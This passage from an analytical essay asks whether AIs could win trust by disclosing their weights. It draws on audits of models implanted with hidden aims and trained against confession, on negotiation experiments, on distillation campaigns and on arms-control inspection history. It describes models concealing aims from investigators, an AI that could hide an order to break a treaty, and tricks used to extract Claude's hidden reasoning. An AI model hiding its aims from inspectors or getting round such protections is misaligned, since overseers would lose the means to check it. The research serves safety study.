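| Chat and one-at-a-time prefilling or similar methods | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and many varied prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied user turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the researchers had implanted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations instead, and they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points with models that had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than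 2.1 points over chat alone.

The last row of the table shows how a tool can do harm. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. In other runs the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One tool pointed to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles.

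A capable rival would probably do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and it never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But the researchers implanted these behaviours with brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops over a model's whole training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI compared a model's activations before and after such training, and inferred what the training was about far more accurately than it could by prompting. A rival can make this comparison only if it has the earlier version, as it would if the AI were a lightly retrained public model.

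### How reliable the tools are now

Anthropic's interpretability team, which built several of these tools, used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the team had turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

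Demand for these tools is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An inspector who could read only an AI's written reasoning would therefore miss more than before and have more reason to insist on white-box access.

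### What the weights leave out

Weights hold a model's dispositions, its abilities and the facts it memorised in training. Its instructions, its notes and the conversation so far make up its context, which it receives as input. In the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, the secret word and the user's gender were in the weights, so every copy of the model had them, but the coded instruction was in the prompt. An investigator with only the weights would have had a model that could follow any such instruction, but no clue to which one the original had received.

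Current plans and bargaining limits are often in the context too. An owner might tell its AI to accept no less than 40% of a disputed resource, or the AI might work out that figure from reports on its own forces. A rival that copies the weights gets neither the order nor the reports. The copy will defend whatever limit the rival gives it, whether 40% or 25%. The rival could calculate the true limit from the weights alone only if the AI's goals, together with facts known to both sides, were enough to determine it.

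Weights can still help a rival infer what is in the context. Suppose the rival thinks the AI's limit is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. It runs the copy 1,000 times with each limit, and the copy opens by demanding 80% in 600 of the runs with the 50% limit but only 200 of the runs with the 30% limit. If the real AI then opens with 80%, the probability that its limit is 50% rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or three quarters. Later offers would refine this estimate. The rest of the copy's instructions would need to roughly match the real AI's. Without the weights, a rival would have to guess how the AI's offers depend on its limit.

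*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents whose weights stay secret. In its example, Alice's agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof keeps the insurer from seeing the budget, but the insurer can infer it from the pattern of the agent's offers.

The paper's remedy randomises the offers so that similar budgets produce similar patterns. For any two neighbouring budgets *b* and *b*′ and any set of possible offer sequences *O*, the method ensures that P(*O* | *b*) ≤ *e*^*ε* P(*O* | *b*′) + *δ*. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, seeing the offers can change the odds between neighbouring budgets by at most about 11%. This limit holds even if the rival has the weights and can calculate every probability, as long as the agent draws fresh random numbers. Budgets far apart remain easier to distinguish.

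Many current agents reveal private information in conversation. In *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0% of the private items in its instructions during negotiations and partly revealed another 48.8%, when nobody had explicitly told it to keep them private. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models as negotiators for a simulated client, and they stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. An agent that already reveals its limit in conversation would lose little more by showing its weights, so the loss would be greater for an AI that could keep its limit secret.

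### When the other side knows the limit

Researchers can measure how much a negotiator loses from a leaked limit by telling its rival the limit. In the bargaining model described earlier, a leak could reduce a weak side's share by two thirds.

Liu found a similar loss against an opponent programmed to offer exactly the agent's limit, and go no higher, once the agent states it. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available, a careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, which fell to 0 when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. For two small language models, the same sentence lowered the score by 0.30 and 0.32 in cases where they reached a deal with or without it and had not already revealed the limit. It also made deals 11 to 18 percentage points less common. These losses largely reflect the opponent's rule, which Liu describes as harsher than the behaviour of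 current language models.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models play both sides and got the opposite result. A buyer and a seller made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's reached the seller's. In some trials neither knew the other's limit, and in others only one did. The table shows the average share of the available gains that a negotiator kept when the other side didn't know its limit and when it did.

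| Model playing both sides | Buyer's share, limit secret | Buyer's share, seller knows limit | Seller's share, limit secret | Seller's share, buyer knows limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

In every case, the negotiator did better once the other side knew its limit. An opponent that didn't know the limit opened with a demand beyond it about two thirds of the time. An informed opponent opened with a milder demand and conceded more, apparently because it knew a deal was possible. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that agents often know what the other side values but fail to use that knowledge. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed, and only weakly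 on how much each side cared about price.

An AI's rival may not be so easily satisfied, since a rival willing to inspect another AI's weights would presumably also train for the negotiation. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as a buyer, the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the available gains when it alone knew the other side's limit. When neither side knew the other's limit, the price moved by only 12% to 21%. A seller trained the same way moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% when it alone was informed. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer typically lost money.

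Whether a seller benefits from knowing the buyer's limit also depends on who makes the offer. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Who Should Know What?*. When the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, all ten models gained more as sellers if they were told the buyer's limit than if both sides were told only whether a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the single offer, nine of the ten gained nothing from knowing the limit or did worse.

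Learning each other's limits doesn't necessarily make it easier for two sides to agree. In one experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact limits, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and profitable trades fell through. Nine of the ten models did worse with full information. Two-sided bargaining went better when the agents had time to talk. With six messages, full information improved the results for seven of the ten models, judged by both how often they agreed and how evenly they split the gains.

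### Finding one secret and ruling out all of them

A spy gains from finding a single useful secret, but an inspector who wants to trust an AI has to rule out every hidden aim that would matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI secretly intends to break a treaty. Its inspection method detects such an aim 58% of the time, the best rate in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the rival's estimate falls only to about 10%, which may still be too high for it to sign. But a 58% chance of discovering what an enemy is hiding would be very useful to a spy, so at this level of reliability, disclosure may expose the AI's secrets without winning it much trust.

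Better tools would make inspections both more convincing and more intrusive. The method that produced descriptions of Claude's unspoken belief that it was in a test also picked out users' occupations. An inspector could promise to use a single probe that detects only whether the AI means to keep the treaty. But once the inspector held the weights, it could train as many other probes as it liked.

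The AI might protect its limit, an order to accept no less than 40%, by showing its weights and keeping its context private. But a private context could also hide an order to break the treaty next spring. To check the AI's present intentions, the inspector would have to see its instructions and notes as well. The AI could delete the 40% figure first, but then the inspector would have to trust that it had deleted nothing else.

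## Observation: what happens when models are copied, leaked or released

A rival could run an AI's weights even if it couldn't find any secrets in them. AI companies already face this danger, since competitors copy their models and some companies publish weights on purpose. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much an AI would lose if a rival gained its capabilities, although companies compete for customers over years, while two AIs might be deciding whether to fight this month.

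### What a copy can do and what it lacks

A rival that gets the weights can run the AI the same day. It can also train the copy further, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

If the two AIs descend from a common ancestor, the rival may be able to merge them by averaging their weights, *w* = *αw*₁ + (1 − *α*)*w*₂. The merged model often has some of the abilities of both. Averaging usually fails for separately trained models, because weights in the same position have different functions in the two networks. A rival that doesn't share an ancestor would have to use distillation instead, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

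Distillation works between any two architectures, but it works better when the rival has the weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but a customer normally sees only the word it picks. To estimate a 10% probability from those words alone, give or take one percentage point, a rival would need about 900 answers to the same prompt (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01²). With a copy of the weights, it could read all the probabilities in a single run.

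The weights are one part of what makes an AI company's product work. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, separates them from the computing power, data, source code, system prompts, operating records, applications and people. A rival that copies the weights gets none of these. It will struggle to train a successor without the data and training code. Its copies will be as good as the owner's, but it can't run as many without more hardware. If the owner runs 100,000 copies at once, a rival with a tenth of the hardware can run 10,000.

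The rival would also be running an AI whose goals conflict with the rival's own. The rival could retrain the copy, but investigators found hidden aims hard to rule out even in small models, so it might never be sure the old goals were gone. A careful rival would keep the copy away from anything important, which would make the copy less useful.

### Copying from outputs alone

Anyone who can buy access to a model can copy some of its abilities without the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of those exchanges. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.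 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives even larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

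Most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, because a student model learns more from it than from the answer alone. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning in full by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Anthropic's software normally returns a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then greatly scaled up its use of the few that worked.

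The companies had to create thousands of false identities and replace accounts as Anthropic banned them, work that a holder of the weights could skip. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning and now blocks requests that look like part of a campaign. A rival with a private copy could read the full reasoning without being blocked or banned.

Distillation nevertheless seems to work well. Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could produce significant gains, and that the gains could extend to subjects the exchanges barely touched. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took a similar view in a joint advisory in September 2026. They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and think it made development significantly faster and cheaper. They also say Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Claude Fable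 5.

It is much less certain how much of these companies' progress came from copying. Anthropic competes with them and campaigns for limits on their access to chips. The agencies' account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of those existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

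Even by Anthropic's account, more than 150 million exchanges didn't give Alibaba a model equal to Claude. The weights would have done so immediately. That difference is the extra loss from showing the weights, and it depends on how much outsiders can already use the AI. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. An AI that works only for its owner is also closed to the public, so it would lose much more by showing its weights than a chatbot that answers anyone who pays.

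### Leaked and published weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had trained that version to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples that one of OpenAI's models had generated.

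Meta couldn't get the files back, but the leak did the company little visible harm. LLaMA was not the best model available, Meta earned its money from advertising, and in July it published the weights of LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use.

Developers have since differed on whether to release weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their leading models but keep the weights secret. If the weights leaked, other companies could sell the same models without having paid to develop them. Mistral, a French company, has published the weights of many of its models, and Amazon released weights of its own in late 2026.

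A company gives up little by publishing a model that trails the leaders, because anyone who wants a stronger one can already buy it. Amazon also rents out hardware for running open models. Meta's leaders argued that publishing weights would bring innovation and better security while still being profitable. Nobel and colleagues add that large companies can use openness to entrench their power.

Secrecy is also weaker evidence of commercial value than it looks, because closed developers may fear being blamed if someone strips a published model of its safeguards. Companies' behavior therefore shows only roughly what weights are worth, but it suggests that their value depends heavily on being ahead of competitors.

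### How fast a copy ages

One way to price a copy of a model is by the cost of training it from scratch. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

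This leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries. The strongest models may also have cost more. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that Mythos and Fable could have used more.

The price of reaching the same capability then falls quickly, because developers keep finding ways to do it with less computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year for the first stage of training between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16 to 60 times a year, based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing power. If the requirement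 falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that needs computing power *C* today will need *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost to match today | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $140 million | $81 million | $47 million |
| 6 times | $140 million | $57 million | $23 million |
| 16 times | $140 million | $35 million | $9 million |
| 60 times | $140 million | $18 million | $2 million |

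Epoch AI estimates that a copy loses half its replacement value in under five months. But only a rival that learns the new training methods can train a replacement that cheaply. The highest estimates probably also reflect some copying, since a small model trained on a larger one's outputs looks very efficient if nobody counts the cost of training the larger one.

Another way to measure a copy's value is by how long a rival would otherwise have to wait for an equally good model. Nobel and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. By that estimate, someone who stole a leading model would have had it for about three months before everyone else could download one as good.

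An AI's rival would probably wait longer than that. Some developers of open models have learned from the outputs of closed ones, which a rival with no access to the AI couldn't do. Companies also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that a chart published by Anthropic includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Disclosing genuine weights might mean disclosing a model like that one.

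A new internal model every month or two soon leaves any single copy out of date. MiniMax seemed to act on this when Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, moving nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

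A copy of a model loses value as newer models surpass it, but it can still do everything it could before. If it can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, it can find the same flaws a year later unless someone has fixed them.

### Whether the owner gets its lead back

A rival that can only run a copied model gains much less than one that can build on it. Suppose the owner is six months ahead and both sides improve at the same steady rate.

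If the rival can only run the copy, it catches up on the day of disclosure but gets no further. After six months, the rival's own models are as good as the copy, which is now useless to it, and the owner has improved enough to be six months ahead again. If the rival can build its next model from the copy, it catches up and stays level with the owner permanently.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much of the owner's method the rival can work out from the weights. This matters more than it used to because, according to Kaplan, algorithmic progress (better ways of training) has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

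The weights reveal some of the developer's method. A rival needs the architecture to run the model, so it learns about any improvement there immediately. It may also recover passages that the model memorised from its training data. But the weights are the result of training, and many important choices leave no readable trace in them: which data the developer discarded, the order in which it used the rest, and which experiments failed. The same is true of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The rival gets a model that is good at the problems, but it doesn't get the problems or the scoring rules.

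When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, it also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but left out the training data and code. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the missing parts, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they could have worked out the method from the weights.

AI companies act as though their methods are a secret separate from their weights. Anthropic discussed reinforcement learning in general terms in December, but according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), it didn't say which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each one contributes. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, had an unusual amount of access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent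 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers.

Even if the weights reveal little about how the owner trained them, a rival may be able to use the AI to rediscover those methods, which could make the copy a lasting gain. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new architectures, and Zhipu had it write practice tasks and grade the answers. A rival with the weights could run thousands of copies on such research, as far as its hardware allowed, and they would recover more of the owner's methods the better the AI was at AI research.

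The distillation campaigns are weak evidence the other way. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 in turn, and other companies have also run repeated campaigns. Companies that could build equally good successors on their own would have less reason to keep copying. But they may find copying cheaper, and they had access only to outputs, not weights.

### From companies to two AIs

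A company that loses its lead for six months and then regains it might lose some customers. For an AI in a crisis, the same temporary loss could be decisive, because a war that starts next week will be over before the copy is out of date. Any lead the AI gives up also weakens its bargaining position in the talks. In the earlier war example, a strong side with a 70% chance of winning would gain nothing from disclosure if copying cut that chance to 60%, even if the two sides split what peace saves equally.

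Rival companies have exchanged some sensitive information to build trust, though on a far smaller scale than sharing weights. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who accepted that competitors would learn from the numbers where the company stood but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. Each company disclosed only a curve on a chart and kept its weights and methods private. OpenAI, which went first, had to publish without knowing whether Anthropic would reciprocate.

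Companies that publish weights can also benefit when other people use them. Amazon can rent hardware to people who run open models, and Meta could hope that outside programmers would improve its models for free. An AI that shows its weights to one rival gets neither benefit, so the deal itself, along with whatever the AI learns from the rival's weights, has to make up for the whole loss.

The weaker AI would be more willing to show its weights because it has little to lose from being copied, like a company whose model trails the leaders. If being copied is the main drawback of disclosure, the stronger AI has the most reason to refuse, and unravelling would fail even if the weights exposed no weak point.

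## History: what states lost and feared to lose by admitting inspectors

Two AIs that might fight are more like states that let foreign inspectors into their weapons factories than like rival companies. The inspecting state wants proof that the other is keeping a treaty, while the inspected state worries that the same visits will teach an enemy how to attack it. This conflict is called the transparency–security trade-off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists it among the challenges of checking agreements on AI. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

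### When both sides can accept inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could secretly build new weapons, and state A may fight or start an arms race to prevent it. Both would do better with a deal in which B doesn't arm and A makes concessions in return. B will keep the deal only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it cheating. A will keep the deal only if inspectors don't learn so much about B's defences that A would rather attack.

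The model runs over many rounds, but a one-round version with illustrative numbers shows how these limits arise. Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100. Without a deal they fight, which leaves A with 45 and B with 35. Under the deal, A gets 55 and B gets 45. If B secretly finishes a new weapon, it can extract 60, but if inspectors catch it first, the deal collapses and B gets 35. If the chance of being caught is *m*, B expects 35*m* + 60(1 − *m*) from cheating, which is less than the 45 it gets under the deal only if *m* is above 60%.

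Without help from inspectors, A would get 45 from attacking. What the inspectors learn raises that payoff, and A will attack once it passes 55. The table compares three cases, which differ in how much inspections would add to the payoff if they were thorough enough to make detection certain. Less thorough inspections add proportionately less.

| Added to A's result from attacking if detection is certain | Lowest detection chance that deters B | Highest detection chance that is safe for B | Deal possible |
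|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | At 60% or more |
| 12.5 | 60% | 80% | Between 60% and 80% |
| 25 | 60% | 40% | No |

Dividing the stakes differently wouldn't make the deal in the last row work. B needs at least 60 − 25*m* to stay honest, and A needs at least 45 + 25*m* to hold off attacking. These add up to 105 for any *m*, but there is only 100 to divide.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspecting a rival, B, gives state A no military advantage, an arms-control deal is always available, however much B could gain by cheating. If inspectors could watch everything, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave A no more exposed than before, and both sides would save the cost of arming and fighting. This result relies on their assumption that B can't arm very much before A has a chance to react.

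In this model, B refuses to let in more inspectors only when openness is dangerous. Mistrust, which people often blame for the failure of arms control, is not enough to make B refuse, because B can always overcome it by letting in more inspectors. The danger of openness resembles the one in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, where proving strength exposes a weak point, except that B is trying to prove restraint.

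The severity of the trade-off depends on what else the inspectors would see. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and slow to produce material for a bomb, so inspectors can monitor them without learning much about a state's other forces. Turning the material into a weapon is quicker, could happen on many military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why Iran, in its nuclear deal with the United States, accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where it had reportedly tested explosives.

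### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar summary. Coe and Vaynman write that it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

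Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because inspections would also have exposed Saddam Hussein's personal security. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, and inspectors needed to search its buildings and question its staff. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, so a thorough search would have shown how his guards protected him.

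Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about inspectors, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the security office or similar sites.

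Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide. Unravelling depends on this inference, which failed here because an Iraq without weapons also had a reason to refuse inspection. Past lies made the mistake easier. According to Time magazine's summary of the CIA's later review, the agency believed Saddam was lying about such weapons because he had lied about them before. An AI that meant to keep its promises but had exploitable weights could face the same problem as Iraq, since refusing inspection would make it look guilty and accepting would be dangerous.

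Other researchers explain Iraq's behaviour differently. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing later research that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a trap in which both new revelations and continued denial made other countries less likely to lift sanctions. Saddam also struggled to control his subordinates. The Belfer Center's summary says that Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide after he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully. The Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer led, reported that Iraq objected to open-ended monitoring because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

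These explanations could all be partly right, but fear of a coup, unlike a wish to deter Iran, explains why Iraq obstructed visits to palaces and security offices in particular.

It's less clear that full inspections would have prevented the war, though Coe and Vaynman believe they would have. Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group established the facts at modest cost, but the group did so after the invasion, when there was no regime left to protect. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a part of the group's report, Saddam wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons, so inspectors would also have had to stay indefinitely.

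The United States may have had other reasons to invade. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into a security school, which thinks the main aim was to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, Saddam could have opened every palace to inspectors and still faced an invasion, and the inspections would have shown the United States how the palaces were laid out.

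### Warships, armies and aircraft

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' largest warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation long before the ship was ready. Governments therefore did not have to choose between checking a rival's compliance and keeping their own dockyards closed.

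The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Spies couldn't reliably detect such preparations, but inspectors could. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked, but Germany had been defeated and had little choice but to accept it.

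Britain refused to accept similar inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

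An AI could face Britain's problem too. If third parties rely on its promises of protection, a rival that finds a weakness in its weights can do damage just by telling those parties about it.

### The INF talks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that a change in inspection methods can make a deal possible. The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to negotiate it between 1980 and 1983. The missiles were on mobile launchers that often moved at night, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site that might be involved in making the missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing inspectors would use the visits to study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

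American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would have exposed their stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix to their article that officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would even have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory.

When talks resumed in 1985, the two sides looked for narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister. Inspectors could then tell which missile was leaving without seeing how the Soviets had built it. Both sides knowingly accepted the risk that the Soviets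 could still hide some violations. The Soviets later complained that the scanner collected images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they would lose by admitting inspectors. In August 1986, during a debate on inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that the generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army but hardly affect the balance of power.

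The Soviet Union did not object to inspections on principle. In 1959, it accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty, where they posed no threat to its military secrets.

### Problems with the historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman chose arms races that differ in period, type of weapon and type of state. Together, these account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off clearly mattered in some very expensive arms races, but a few cases chosen by the people who proposed the theory can't show how often it decides the outcome.

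Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares all 24 technologies on its list of modern weapons by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets because inspectors also see much of what surrounds it. States almost never reached agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing system of verification.

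The two studies disagree about one important case, although Vaynman co-wrote both. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missile launchers in 1972, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 agreement to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in military missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. Both explanations fit the trade-off, so the case supports the theory less than it might seem to.

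The danger that inspections posed is also hard to measure separately from whether states reached a deal. Coe and Vaynman judge it largely by what leaders and their advisers said, and leaders who don't want a deal have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The United States also sometimes called for inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. An AI could offer mutual disclosure of weights for the same reason.

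Politics may matter more than inspection methods. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before its technical problems matter, and doubts that today's great powers are. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, also attributes the INF Treaty to political upheaval in each country, which made the other less certain that it was facing the same determined enemy. A deal therefore became worth the risk, provided it came with strict monitoring. If so, the two sides were already looking for a treaty when the scanner helped them write one.

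Historians have much better evidence of what states feared from inspections than of what they lost. Inspections exposed Iraq to espionage, but Britain refused them, so nobody found out how much harm they would have done there. Soviet agencies decided in the 1980s that their earlier fears had been exaggerated. An AI deciding whether to show its weights could also overestimate the danger.

### Better analysis makes inspection more revealing

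Advances in technology might ease the trade-off by letting inspectors learn more from less access. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that they could also make it worse, because the tools that detect cheating can extract other secrets from the same data.

Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a certain size, and a joint body checks records of how each country uses its chips. Even summaries of those records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing equipment is. An analyst who combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption could learn much more. A rival might also extract more from stored data years later, using better tools.

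Daley describes a possible loop in which a country that fears these inferences shares less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Science alone can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

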